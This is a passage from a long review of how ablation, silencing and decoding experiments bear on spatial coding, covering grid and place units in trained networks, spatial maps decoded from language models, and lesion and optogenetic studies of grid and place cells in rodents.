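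The researchers trained three two-agent networks with the stronger penalty. These still had lower grid scores and higher border scores than the one-agent networks, so the task probably caused the change in tuning. But the researchers didn't ablate units in these control networks, so it's unclear why the networks became less sensitive to ablation.

They could have answered much of this with networks they already had. The two-agent networks could track a single agent with an error below 10 cm, without further training. Removing units from these networks during single-agent tracking would have allowed a comparison of both kinds of network on the same task, with the same decoder and a similar starting error.

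The best argument against a more distributed code comes from the same paper. Redman and colleagues also mapped each unit's activity against the displacement from one agent to the other, instead of either agent's position. Most units carried little information about this displacement, but a few carried a lot, and many of those were most active when the agents were close together. The researchers reasoned that these units should matter because the agents are hardest to tell apart when they are close. Removing them did significantly more harm than removing random units, and more than removing grid, border or band units.

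The two-agent networks therefore relied heavily on particular units, but the usual labels didn't identify them. A map of one agent's position averages over all the other agent's positions, so a unit that signals "the agents are close" can look almost untuned. Part of the harm from removing these units may reflect how often the agents were close, since small displacements were the most common in the data. That frequency affects how much the units matter on average, but not the finding that the networks relied on them.

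*Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* describes a similar case in a gaze-tracking network. The 22 silenced units, half a percent of the total, were chosen for their large weights in a decoder for position, not for their grid or border scores. Without them, the network no longer did better than one trained with no information about its own eye movements.

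### Why band units might do the integrating

In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) pruned the connections between groups of units to trace how information flows through a path-integrating network. Velocity goes first to the band units. Band and grid units then carry out the integration together, and the grid units output the location. This fits the ablation results fairly well, since removing band units cuts off the integration's velocity input, while removing grid units mostly affects the output, at least until enough of them are gone.

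Another reason for a network to integrate with stripes is that it needs fewer units. A set of band units only has to track movement in one direction, so it can be a ring with a bump of activity that moves round as the agent moves. A grid circuit that integrates in two dimensions needs a sheet of units covering every combination of the two directions. With 30 units per direction, two rings need 60 units and a sheet needs 900.

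Chu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, tested this with hand-built circuits that followed noisy paths of 1,200 steps. A circuit made only of bands was accurate with 225 neurons. A circuit made only of grids had errors roughly ten times larger with 225 or 400 neurons, and needed 900 to come close to the accuracy of the 225-neuron band circuit. A combined circuit fell between the two once it had at least 400 neurons. The band circuit's advantage here was that it needed fewer neurons, since the grid circuit could also integrate paths when it was large enough.

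The same paper argues that grid units serve to represent distance. If one place is 30 cm east and 40 cm north of another, the straight-line distance is 50 cm, but adding the two displacements gives 70 cm. The researchers took networks that received no velocity input and trained them to keep distances in the code proportional to distances on the floor. Networks trained on straight-line distance developed grid units, while those trained on the sum developed band units. In hand-built populations, a grid code matched straight-line distance with a normalised error of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for two sets of bands at right angles.

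That last comparison somewhat understates how well bands can represent distance. Schøyen and colleagues found stripes in three directions, not two, and three evenly spaced directions should distort distances much less than two at right angles. A network with such bands may not need grid units to represent distance either.

But if the argument is even partly right, position error is a poor test of grid units. A network that lost them might still estimate its position accurately but be worse at estimating the distance between two places, and none of the three ablation studies would have detected this.

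These findings may not carry over to the brain. Dorrell and Whittington note that in the leading hand-built models, grid cells are vital to path integration and work with cells tuned to both position and direction of movement. Measurements of brain connections support those models. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that brains and standard trained networks seem to path integrate in fundamentally different ways, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

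The task and the room also matter. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* has no grid units. It does not receive its starting position and has to infer its location by exploring. In the three ablation studies, the network received its starting position and the arena was an empty square.

Grid cells can make a much larger difference in rooms where different places look alike. *The Role of Grid Cells in Reducing Spatial Aliasing* (2026) describes a model whose place cells respond to the distance and direction of walls, so places far apart with similar walls produce similar activity. Adding grid cells reduced this confusion by about 99.3% in a cross-shaped environment, averaged over five trials. The improvement in a maze with repeated corridors was substantial but less consistent. The grid cells were an added source of path integration, so the comparison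 doesn't show that a lattice works better than stripes.

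## Does the network use the spatial information that can be decoded from it?

The three path-integration studies silenced units, while Luo, Mok and Love excluded units and refitted the decoder. The two tests can give different results for the same unit, because a network may contain information that none of its later stages use.

### Information that nothing reads

Suppose an agent spends half its time at the west end of a corridor and half at the east end. Units A and B are both active only at the east end. The network outputs "east" when A is active and "west" otherwise, and B's activity does not reach any later stage.

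| Unit removed | Accuracy of a refitted decoder | Accuracy of the network after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A | 100% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 100% |

A decoder can recover the agent's position perfectly from B alone, even though the network never uses B. Excluding A and refitting the decoder makes A look as dispensable as B, because the new decoder uses B instead. The network can't do this because its weights don't change.

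Information that a network doesn't use may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. It can even survive to the last step. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that picks the answer with the highest score, which is always the first answer. The second answer's score never exceeds the first's, but it varies so reliably with the correct answer that a decoder could work out the correct answer from it every time.

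Decoding does not always show which activity a trained network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, decoders could recover the count from the image patches that showed objects, but replacing the activity at those patches no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing that activity did change the answer, even though decoders could recover little about the count from it.

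A decoder's weights are also a poor guide to what the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both a decoder and a language model used flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the decoder used. Luo and colleagues' ranking by coefficients therefore identifies the units their decoder relies on, which may not be the ones the network relies on.

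### Maps inside language models

Language models are a useful test case because researchers can decode locations from their activity and also have them answer questions or steer an agent. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models. They trained linear decoders to estimate latitude and longitude from the activity at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each name. With the largest model, the decoder explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places it hadn't trained on.

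Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that decoding coordinates from the model's activity didn't show that the model used them. The map might even have come from the decoder rather than the model. If the model had only one signal per country, a decoder could learn each country's coordinates and place every city at the centre of its country. When they withheld whole countries from the decoder's training, its average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 but stayed below the 0.5 expected by chance. The model's activity therefore probably held more than country labels, though they noted that a hierarchy of regional labels could also explain the result.

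Some of the decoded map comes from how place names are used in text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which summarise the words that each word tends to appear near. These vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variance for the same places, without any network processing the names.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual units, which they called "space neurons", whose activity tracked location. Tuning alone doesn't show that later layers use a unit's output, so they went too far in considering these units very strong evidence that the model used spatial features. In a more relevant test, they silenced one unit at a time in the smallest Llama-2 model while it predicted text from Wikipedia, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. For one space unit, all ten concerned climate. For another, all ten concerned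 Europe, and in five of them the missing word was "Europe" itself. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which means the correct token's probability fell to about an eighth of its previous value.

Ablating any unit would give a list of the ten predictions that worsened most, and many of the articles were about places, so some geographical examples were likely. Gurnee and Tegmark report neither an average effect nor results for random units. Still, chance alone is unlikely to have produced ten out of ten examples on one subject for both units. The two units probably influenced the model's predictions, but the first may represent a type of climate, which varies with latitude, rather than location itself.

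### Editing the decoded location

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) later tested the map by changing it. In *More than Correlation*, they gave the small language model GPT-Neo the name of a city and had it predict the country. They edited the activity at the end of the city's name in 80 steps, so that a decoder would place the city either closer to its true location or further away. Moving the decoded location away cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to almost zero. Moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

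Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best. The edits may also have differed greatly in size. With a linear decoder and a squared-error loss, each step changes the decoder's error by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 10%, 80 steps towards the true location shrink the error to about 0.02% of its original value, while 80 steps away multiply it by about 2,000. Activity that far from normal could ruin a prediction whatever the model used that activity for, and Chen and colleagues don't report a random edit of the same size for this test.

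They also edited the activity for Tokyo so that the decoder placed it in Buenos Aires. The scores for South American countries rose and those for Asian countries fell, but not enough to change the answer. This is better evidence because the scores shifted in the direction a map predicts. However, the scores came from a classifier the researchers had trained on the model's last layer, so the test shows that the edit reached that layer, not that the model itself would have used it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that the researchers tested only the match with real geography. A structure based on which place names occur together in text might have produced similar shifts.

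Information that is equally easy to decode can differ greatly in how well it controls the output. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) decoded the relation between two objects almost perfectly from a small Llama model. They then added a signal for one relation to the model's activity and asked where the object was. The answer matched the signal in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suspect that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't obviously explain the much worse result for "behind". The successes are also ambiguous, because the signal was added just before the model answered and may have just made it say a word such as "above" without changing any internal layout of the objects.

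### Silencing spatial units during navigation

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) silenced spatially tuned units in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B while it navigated a 5-by-5 grid. The model had up to ten moves to guide an agent to a goal. The prompt described the grid in one of six formats. Two gave coordinates, two laid the grid out in symbols or words, and two used prose.

Martorell recorded 4,096 units in each of the model's 32 layers, or 131,072 in total. A unit that tracks position in only one format might just be responding to the wording of the prompt, so Martorell looked for units whose activity correlated significantly with the same variable in all six formats.

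| Variable | Units that tracked it in all six formats |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent was in one particular square | 0 |
| The agent's x coordinate | 448 |
| The agent's y coordinate | 258 |
| Whether the agent was at the border | 373 |
| Whether the chosen move was correct | 286 |

The model thus had units that tracked each coordinate but no place units that worked across formats. Martorell then silenced groups of units while the model navigated using one of the coordinate formats.

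| Units silenced | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 59% |
| The 286 that tracked correct moves in all formats | 100 | 55% |
| Those that tracked position in all formats | 50 | 62% |
| All that tracked correct moves in the format tested | 10 | No coherent moves |

The differences between the first three conditions are too small to interpret. The 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from −18 to +10 points for the 286 units and from −14 to +20 points for the position units. The intact model had scored 66% in an earlier set of 100 trials with the same format, so its two scores differed by more than the apparent 4-point drop from silencing the 286 units. Reliably detecting a true drop of 4 points would take about 2,400 trials per condition.

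The experiment does show that the model could succeed without these units far more often than the roughly 10% expected by chance. Martorell concludes that units common to all formats are a minor part of the spatial code, and that format-specific units are enough for this task. This is plausible, but the strict selection made a small effect likely. The 286 units are only 0.2% of the total, and each had to pass a demanding significance test in all six formats, including two where the model succeeded in fewer than 20% of trials. When Martorell required only five formats, the number rose to 1,560. Units that narrowly failed the stricter test could easily have carried the same information, so silencing all 1,560 would have been a useful next step.

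The 286 units may also play no part in choosing a move. Martorell measured their activity as the model produced its move, so they might reflect the model's confidence in a choice it had already made. They would then be like unit B in the corridor, informative to a decoder but irrelevant to the choice.

### Why the collapse tells us little

In the last condition of the experiment, Martorell silenced 59.7% of all units, or about 78,000. The model stopped giving coherent answers, and this also happened when Martorell silenced the selected units only in the middle layers. Martorell takes this as a sign that spatial information is spread across many units that also serve other purposes.

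The collapse itself doesn't support that conclusion, because removing so much of a language model would almost certainly break it, whatever the units represented. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, removed random parts of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Removing 1% cut its accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 71% to 50%, and on a mathematics test from 50% to 13%. Removing 10% reduced its accuracy to zero on all four tests. They counted rows and columns of the weight matrices as neurons, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with Martorell's, but his 59.7% is much larger than 10%.

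Even a collapse after a small removal can be uninformative. Ji and colleagues got the same scores of zero by removing 90 neurons that were highly active on four very different prompts. That result is not good evidence that those neurons held the model's knowledge of mathematics.

An agent that had lost only its sense of space should still answer "up" or "left", but choose badly. After ablation, Martorell's model couldn't produce usable moves, so the experiment couldn't measure its sense of space. Martorell also suspects that most of the units tuned in only one format reflect the text of the prompt, which further weakens the case that they form a spatial code.

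### When an intervention has no effect

If silencing or editing has no effect, the experimenter may have disturbed the wrong activity. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) could decode an entire maze from the activity at a single token, but they struggled to change the network's behaviour by editing what the decoder had found.

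Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, succeeded with a different method. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one maze-solving network, two features represented each open connection between squares, one specific to that connection and one shared by all open connections. When Spies and colleagues edited the separate features, the network chose routes as if the maze had changed. They think the earlier edits failed because a linear decoder finds a single direction, and editing along it also disturbs the shared feature.

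Switching features on worked better than switching them off, so silencing alone would have underestimated how much the network used them. Silencing may also underestimate how much the model uses Martorell's position units. A more sensitive test would set those units to the values they usually have when the agent is in another square, and check whether the model then moves the agent as if it were in that square.

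### Removing directions layer by layer

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) identified when a network stops needing the information it uses to work out its position. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on written walks around 4-by-4 grids, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The squares' random names changed with each walk, so only the directions revealed where each square was. One model learned to predict the next step of a random walk, and the others learned to write out the shortest path between two squares.

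The researchers set all activity at the earlier direction words to zero as it entered one layer, but kept the activity at the square names and the final direction. If the model then failed, that layer or a later one still depended on the activity at the earlier direction words.

The random-walk model had to name the starting square of walks that returned to it. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, removing the directions in early layers left accuracy near zero, but removing them at layer 8 or later left it at 100%. A linear decoder for the squares' coordinates improved similarly with depth, explaining 15% of the variance at layer 1 and about 93% at layer 8. Zeroing the directions early did not simply break the network, because accuracy on two-step loops was already 100% when they were removed at layer 2.

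By layer 8, then, the model had converted the directions into another form and no longer needed the originals. The decoded coordinates are the obvious candidate for that form, but the experiment removed only the directions and did not alter the coordinates. To confirm that the model used the coordinates, the researchers would have to edit them and check whether it named the square at the new position.

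The shortest-path models recovered only gradually and needed the direction words in all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues infer that these models never form a self-sufficient map and instead keep integrating the path. That may be right, but these models also had a different task, and a model that has to write out a whole route might still attend to the directions even if it had a map.

The clearest evidence that a network uses its spatial information comes from layer 1 of the random-walk model. The researchers copied the output of that layer's attention heads, which pass information between tokens, from one prompt into another with a different final direction. In 97.4% of trials, the model kept its own current square but moved in the copied direction, as the researchers had expected.

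Baumgartner and colleagues then repeated the test with only one of the layer's 12 heads working at a time. Six of them could each transfer the direction in at least 60% of trials. Several heads seem to carry the same signal, which looks more like redundancy than what Baumgartner and colleagues call distributed processing.

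## What lesions and silencing in animals show about spatial coding

An experimenter can silence any set of units in an artificial network but can rarely choose cells so freely in an animal. A lesion destroys a region of the brain, and genetic methods usually disable a class of cells that share a gene. Both the region and the class contain cells with many kinds of tuning, so the results are hard to link to grid cells, place cells or any other tuning type.

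### Most stellate cells are not grid cells

Stellate cells are excitatory neurons in layer 2 of the medial entorhinal cortex, the layer where grid cells are densest. Tennant, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Stellate Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Are Required for Spatial Learning*, gave mice a virus that made these cells produce part of the tetanus toxin, which stops a cell from passing signals on. They then trained the mice to run along a virtual corridor and stop in a reward zone. Stripes marked the zone on four of every five trials. On the fifth, without stripes, the mouse had to judge how far it had run.

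Six control mice, whose virus carried only a fluorescent protein, took 7.3 days on average to qualify for the next stage of training. Six mice with low levels of the toxin took 10.5 days, and four with high levels had still not qualified after 19 days. All the mice learned to run faster between trials, so even the worst affected learned something about the task.

The mice also did worse when stripes marked the zone, so the impairment wasn't limited to path integration. Tennant and colleagues note that some models of the grid circuit predict this, because in them landmarks drive the same cells that integrate movement. But the stellate cells might instead lie downstream of the path integrator and only relay its output.

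To see what stellate cells respond to, Rowland, Obenhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Functional properties of stellate cells in medial entorhinal cortex layer II*, gave these cells a protein that silences them under green light. They recorded 578 cells in seven foraging mice, then flashed the light and identified 75 as stellate because they fell silent within 5 milliseconds.

| Tuning | Tagged stellate cells | Other recorded cells |
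|---|---|---|
| Grid | 25.3% | 35.6% |
| Running speed | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Head direction | 12.0% | 9.1% |
| Border | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| None of these | 56.0% | 41.6% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some cells had more than one kind of tuning. The other cells probably included some untagged stellate cells, so the two columns don't fully separate stellate cells from the rest.

Even the 25% figure depends on how researchers identify stellate cells. An earlier study identified them by when each cell fired relative to a brain rhythm, and found that about 3% were grid cells. When Rowland and colleagues applied that rule to their tagged cells, it missed nearly a fifth of them.

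If the two groups' mouse lines pick out similar stellate cells, the toxin silenced more than twice as many unclassified cells as grid cells. The mice could have needed either type. Stellate cells also supply nearly all the excitatory input that some parts of the hippocampus receive from the medial entorhinal cortex. Silencing them removes that input whatever the cells encode, and the mice could have needed it.

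The control virus ruled out effects of the surgery and the infection, but the experiment had no equivalent of a random-removal control. Silencing neighbouring pyramidal cells would be the obvious choice, but these cells send their output elsewhere, so the comparison still couldn't separate the effects of tuning from those of wiring.

Learning slowed as the toxin reached more cells. This doesn't show that the code is distributed, because a selective code with many cells for each place would also get worse gradually.

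### Do place cells need grid cells?

In some models, a place cell adds up inputs from grid cells with different spacings and fires where their peaks coincide. If real place cells had no other source of spatial information, they would lose their place fields when the grid cells died.

Hales, Schlesiger and colleagues (2014), in *Medial entorhinal cortex lesions only partially disrupt hippocampal place cells*, tested this by injecting a toxin into the medial entorhinal cortex of rats. The toxin destroyed 83% of the region on average and 95% of layer 2. The researchers then recorded hippocampal cells in five lesioned rats and three controls.

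The place fields survived, but they were 94% larger and the cells had 57% less spatial information. When the researchers decoded position from groups of 15 to 44 cells, the error was 38.4 cm in lesioned rats and 22.7 cm in controls. The fields also shifted more between sessions, although they were still more stable than chance after a day. The fields were no better in rats with slightly more surviving tissue, so a few spared grid cells probably don't explain why the fields survived.

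Destroying a whole region is more informative when a function survives than when it fails. Place fields survived, so they don't depend on the region's grid cells or on any other cell type found only there. The loss of precision is harder to interpret because the lesion killed the region's other cells as well as its grid cells.

Later lesion studies also found that place fields survive, but that the damage depends on the test. According to *The medial entorhinal cortex is necessary for the stimulus control*, place fields in lesioned mice stopped following distant landmarks but still followed nearby ones. *Medial entorhinal cortex lesions induce degradation of CA1 place cell firing stability* reports that fields in lesioned rats became less stable when the animals had to rely on their own movements.

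Disease can also disrupt grid cells more than place cells. *Impaired speed encoding and grid cell periodicity in a mouse model* reports that grid firing had almost completely broken down in mice with a brain disease involving the protein tau. Other studies of the same strain found that place cells were less stable and less informative but still had firing fields.

*Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs* (Lian and Burkitt, 2021) shows how place fields could form without grid cells. In the model, 100 hippocampal cells learn to represent their inputs with as little activity as possible. When the inputs were sufficiently varied grid cells, the hippocampal cells developed single place fields that together covered the floor. They could also develop place fields from 600 inputs made by smoothing random numbers, essentially the blurred noise that critics compared with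 grid units in artificial networks. A selective code in one region can therefore come from a distributed code in the region that feeds it.

In a healthy brain, place cells do seem to use input from grid cells, and they seem to work less precisely without it. NYSCF's *Uncovering the Secrets Of Our Internal GPS*, a summary from a research funder, describes an experiment in which Stanford researchers knocked out the gene HCN1 in the medial entorhinal cortex of mice. This widened the spacing of the grid cells, reportedly without affecting the cells around them. Place fields also grew, and the mice had more trouble finding a goal that moved each day.

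### The water maze and recovery from lesions

In the Morris water maze, a rat swims around a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. Hales and colleagues compared 20 control rats with three groups of eight rats with lesions of the hippocampus, the medial entorhinal cortex or both. Each day began with a 60-second test of how long the rat searched in the correct quarter of the pool.

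| Lesion | First day above chance in the test | Average swim to the platform in week 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 116 cm |
| Hippocampus | 4 | 139 cm |
| Medial entorhinal cortex | 5 | 149 cm |
| Both | 8 | 170 cm |

Losing either structure did about the same harm, and losing both did more. Each can therefore support some learning without the other, and a lesion of one reveals only the deficits the other can't make up for. But when the researchers measured how long rats spent in a 30 cm circle around the platform's location, rats with one lesion did as badly as rats with both, so precise memory seemed to need both structures.

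By the third week, the lesioned groups still swam longer routes than the controls, but their test scores no longer differed significantly. An experimenter who looked only at those scores might conclude that neither structure matters for finding a place.

A further experiment suggests that the lesioned rats had learned something different from what control rats learned. After five days of training, the researchers surrounded the pool with a curtain, put up new landmarks and moved the platform to the opposite quarter. Control rats quickly learned the new location. Rats with entorhinal lesions searched the old quarter for the first two days, and in five days they never spent more time than expected by chance in the small circle around the new platform. These rats had far less training than the ones that recovered over three weeks, so more practice might have made them more flexible. Even so,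 a normal score doesn't show that the normal code has returned.

Ekstrom, Arnold and Iaria (2014) note in *A critical review of the allocentric spatial representation and its neural underpinnings* that the whole maze is visible from a single viewpoint, so an animal may be able to solve the task by matching what it sees to a remembered view. They argue that map-like memory depends on a network of brain regions, and that not all of it requires the hippocampus.

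Damage also has different effects before and after learning. In *Relative contributions of CA3 and medial entorhinal cortex to memory in rats*, rats learned to alternate between the arms of a plus-shaped maze before surgery. Lesions of CA3, a part of the hippocampus, impaired them more than entorhinal lesions did. Four of the rats with entorhinal lesions returned to their pre-surgery performance after two days of testing. These rats may have relearned the task with their remaining brain tissue, or they may never have relied heavily on the entorhinal cortex for it.

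More damage doesn't always cause a larger deficit. Tennant and colleagues found that eight control mice preferred an object that had moved, while eight mice without output from stellate cells in the medial entorhinal cortex showed no preference. Hales and colleagues found no such impairment in rats that had lost most of that region.

This conflict may be smaller than it looks. The control rats' preference for the moved object was only borderline significant (p = 0.058), so the test had little chance of detecting an impairment. Cutting off one class of cell may also disturb the rest of the circuit more than removing the whole circuit does, much as cutting one unit's connection to itself harmed the *Space Invaders* network more than removing the unit.

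### Disrupting one signal and sparing others

Some researchers have disrupted one kind of spatial tuning while leaving most others intact. In *Lesions of the Head Direction Cell System Increase Hippocampal Place Field Repetition*, Harland, Grieves and colleagues (2017) damaged the lateral mammillary nuclei, two small structures that the head-direction system depends on. They compared six lesioned rats with six controls in a maze of four identical compartments, arranged either in parallel or facing different directions.

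A head-direction cell that fires when the rat faces north can't help tell parallel compartments apart, because north is towards the same wall in each. It can help when the compartments face different ways, because north is then towards a different wall in each.

The researchers correlated each place cell's activity maps across compartments, so a high correlation means that the cell's field repeats.

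| Arrangement | Control cells with a correlation of 0.5 or more | Lesioned rats' cells with a correlation of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 65% | 63% |
| Facing different ways | 18% | 44% |

This is unusually good evidence because general damage can't easily explain it. The lesioned rats' place fields were less stable in an ordinary cylinder, and instability should make the maps of the compartments less alike. Instead, the maps became more alike, and only when the compartments were arranged so that direction could distinguish them.

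The effect was incomplete, perhaps partly because the lesions destroyed between 63% and 100% of the target. It is also unclear whether place cells use the head-direction signal directly. Inactivating the anterior thalamus, another part of the head-direction system, disrupts grid cells too, so the lesion may have affected place cells through grid cells or border cells.

Miao, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Parvalbumin and Somatostatin Interneurons Control Different Space-Coding Networks*, targeted two classes of interneuron, cells that inhibit nearby neurons. They used a virus to give one class or the other an artificial receptor, then silenced those cells for several hours with a drug that binds only to this receptor (Kavli Institute for Systems Neuroscience, *Interneuron Networks Control Distinct Elements of The Brain´s Positioning System*, 2017).

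Silencing interneurons containing the protein parvalbumin obscured the grid pattern with noise and weakened the tuning of speed cells. Silencing those containing somatostatin did not affect grid or speed cells but blurred the fields of aperiodic cells, whose distinct fields form no regular pattern. Neither treatment affected border or head-direction cells.

Each treatment serves as a control for the other. If noise simply spoiled grid patterns more easily than other kinds of tuning, silencing the somatostatin cells should have spoiled them too. Grid cells and aperiodic cells also depend on different inhibitory cells, which is evidence that these cell types are more than labels imposed by experimenters.

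Some of the labels may still be wrong. *Visual stimulus features that elicit activity in object-vector cells* suggests that the aperiodic cells could be object-vector cells, which fire at a certain distance and direction from an object. If so, their fields look irregular only because the experimenters mapped them against the floor. The division also doesn't hold everywhere in the brain. According to *Somatostatin expressing GABAergic interneurons in the medial entorhinal cortex*, suppressing either class of interneuron in part of the hippocampus doesn't change the information that place cells carry.

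These experiments measured firing but not behaviour, so they don't show what the animals can no longer do. Gil, Ancau and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*. They removed NMDA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate, from the region behind the hippocampus that includes the medial entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid firing and made the mice worse at path integration, while the other spatially tuned cells in the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus seemed unaffected.

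This is much better evidence that path integration needs grid cells than a lesion of the whole region could provide. The result also differs from that in the path-integrating networks in which removing grid units did no more harm than removing random ones. However, the treatment changed the receptors of many cells besides grid cells. Even with normal tuning, those other cells may have been abnormal in ways that matter for behaviour.

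*Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* reports that young mice with a form of Alzheimer's disease were modestly impaired at path integration although their grid patterns were intact. The timing of their grid cells' firing relative to other cells had changed. In older mice the grid patterns had deteriorated as well, and path integration was worse. Path integration may need both the grid pattern and the right timing, so if Gill and colleagues' treatment also disturbed timing, the loss of the grid pattern may not account for the whole impairment they found.

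### Activating chosen place cells

Researchers can target cells by their tuning if they first record the cells and then aim light at the ones they want. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, did this in mice running along a 2-metre virtual track. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to stop and lick in a reward zone that began at 160 cm. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial.

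In each session the researchers recorded about 600 hippocampal cells, of which about 140 were place cells. They activated one chosen group of cells whenever the mouse reached 105 cm. When they chose place cells with fields in the reward zone, about 15 cells responded on average, and the mice licked more at 105 cm, as though they had already reached the reward zone. Licking increased more when more cells responded.

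Activating place cells for the start of the track made mice overshoot the reward zone on more runs, as if their estimate of position had jumped back, but didn't increase licking. The overshooting matters because licking alone could reflect an expectation of reward, with no sense of place. Robinson and colleagues estimate that one or two of the activated reward-zone cells may have encoded reward itself.

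Activating non-place cells had no detectable effect on licking, even though more cells responded. The stellate-cell experiment lacked this kind of control.

Activating place cells suppressed other place cells, including some that the light had not targeted, and many cells' fields had moved by the end of the session. The light probably also reached some cells above and below the plane that the microscope recorded. The behaviour therefore reflects a change in the activity of the whole network, not just the activity of the 15 cells.

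De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) stimulated a reward pathway in sleeping mice whenever a place cell fired. After waking, the mice were more likely to visit that cell's place field. The cell's firing only set the timing of the reward, and Robinson and colleagues note that the stimulation probably also rewarded activity in many other cells that tended to fire at the same time. The result shows that the place cell's firing during sleep was still linked to a place, but it doesn't show that the cell could direct the animal there by itself.

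### Why steering behaviour does not identify the code

Cells are sufficient for a behaviour if activating them produces it, at least while the rest of the brain is working. They are necessary if the behaviour fails without them. Neither implies the other. If a place signal has ten copies and the next stage responds to any one of them, each copy is sufficient and none is necessary. The 15 activated cells were about a third of the reward-zone cells in the microscope's view, and the hippocampus has many more outside it, so silencing those 15 might not have changed the behaviour.

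Stellate cells could easily be the opposite case. The mice couldn't learn normally without them, but activating them all at once presumably wouldn't signal any particular place.

Showing that activating one unit is sufficient to shift the position estimate also does not rule out a distributed code. In the corridor with 16 positions and four binary units, the units for 2 and 1 are active at position 3. Switching on the unit for 8 as well changes the decoder's output from 3 to 11, even though that unit is active at half of all positions.

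The two codes give different results if the experimenter activates the same unit in several places. In the distributed code, switching on the unit for 8 at position 5 gives 13 instead of 11. In the selective code, the place unit for 11 always gives 11, provided its signal overrides that of the unit for the agent's true position. Robinson and colleagues activated cells only at 105 cm. A more direct test of the code would be to activate the same reward-zone cells at several points along the track and check whether the mice always behaved as if they were in the reward zone.

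The lack of a behavioural effect from activating non-place cells doesn't rule out a distributed code. Stefanini and colleagues could decode position from such cells, but only from their combined pattern of activity. Activating an arbitrary group of them would probably produce a pattern that matches no place, so we would have no reason to expect a particular behaviour. A fairer test would recreate the pattern that non-place cells normally produce in the reward zone.

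The same method could in principle test whether the reward-zone place cells are necessary for the task if the light silenced cells instead of exciting them. The experimenter would silence these cells in some sessions and an equal number of equally active non-place cells in others, before the animal had time to relearn the task.

Some of the newest experiments still target genetic classes of cells. *Beyond place cells*, a 2026 commentary, describes an experiment that activated several families of hippocampal interneurons and recorded how each affected the others and pyramidal cells. Activating any one of three families suppressed every group of cells recorded. The results help explain how the circuit produces spatial firing, but a manipulation that affects so many groups of cells can't isolate the contribution of cells with one kind of tuning.

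## How the choice of ablation method changes the result

Even in an artificial network, where experimenters can remove any units, they have to decide what value the removed units should take, how many to remove together, and whether single units are the right things to remove. They also have to consider how the rest of the network might react. Each of these can change which units look important, even when the network's code for space stays the same.

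### What replaces a removed unit

After a unit is ablated, the units it connects to still receive some value in place of its output. In most of the spatial experiments that value was zero. The experimenter can instead use the unit's mean activity, or its activity on another input chosen at random, which is called resampling.

Suppose a network tracks an agent along a corridor with positions 0 to 9. It estimates position by adding the activity of two units, a tuned unit and a steady unit, and subtracting 5. The tuned unit's activity equals the position. The steady unit's activity is 4.9 or 5.1 at random, so it averages 5 and carries no information about position. The intact network is off by 0.1 on average.

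| Replacement value | Average error without the steady unit | Average error without the tuned unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| The unit's mean | 0 | 2.5 |
| Its activity at a random position | 0.1 | 3.3 |

Zeroing makes the steady unit look slightly more important than the tuned one. The network always subtracts 5, so it needs a value near 5 from the steady unit, but a constant would work just as well. The steady unit looks irrelevant under the other two methods.

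Banino and colleagues and Schøyen and colleagues silenced tuned units without matching the controls for activity. Repeating their experiments with each unit held at its mean activity instead of silenced would show how much of the harm came from removing a high steady level of activity. The tuned and control units could still differ in how much their activity varies, so this would only partly replace a matched control.

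Replacing a unit's activity with its mean can still disrupt the network. In the earlier corridor with 16 positions, code A had one place unit per position and code B had four binary units. Suppose the decoder for code A picks the most active unit, and the experimenter ablates either the place unit for position 11 or the binary unit that represents 8.

| Replacement value | Accuracy of code A | Accuracy of code B |
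|---|---|---|
| Zero | 94% | 50% |
| The unit's mean | 100% | 0% |
| Its activity at a random position | 91% | 50% |

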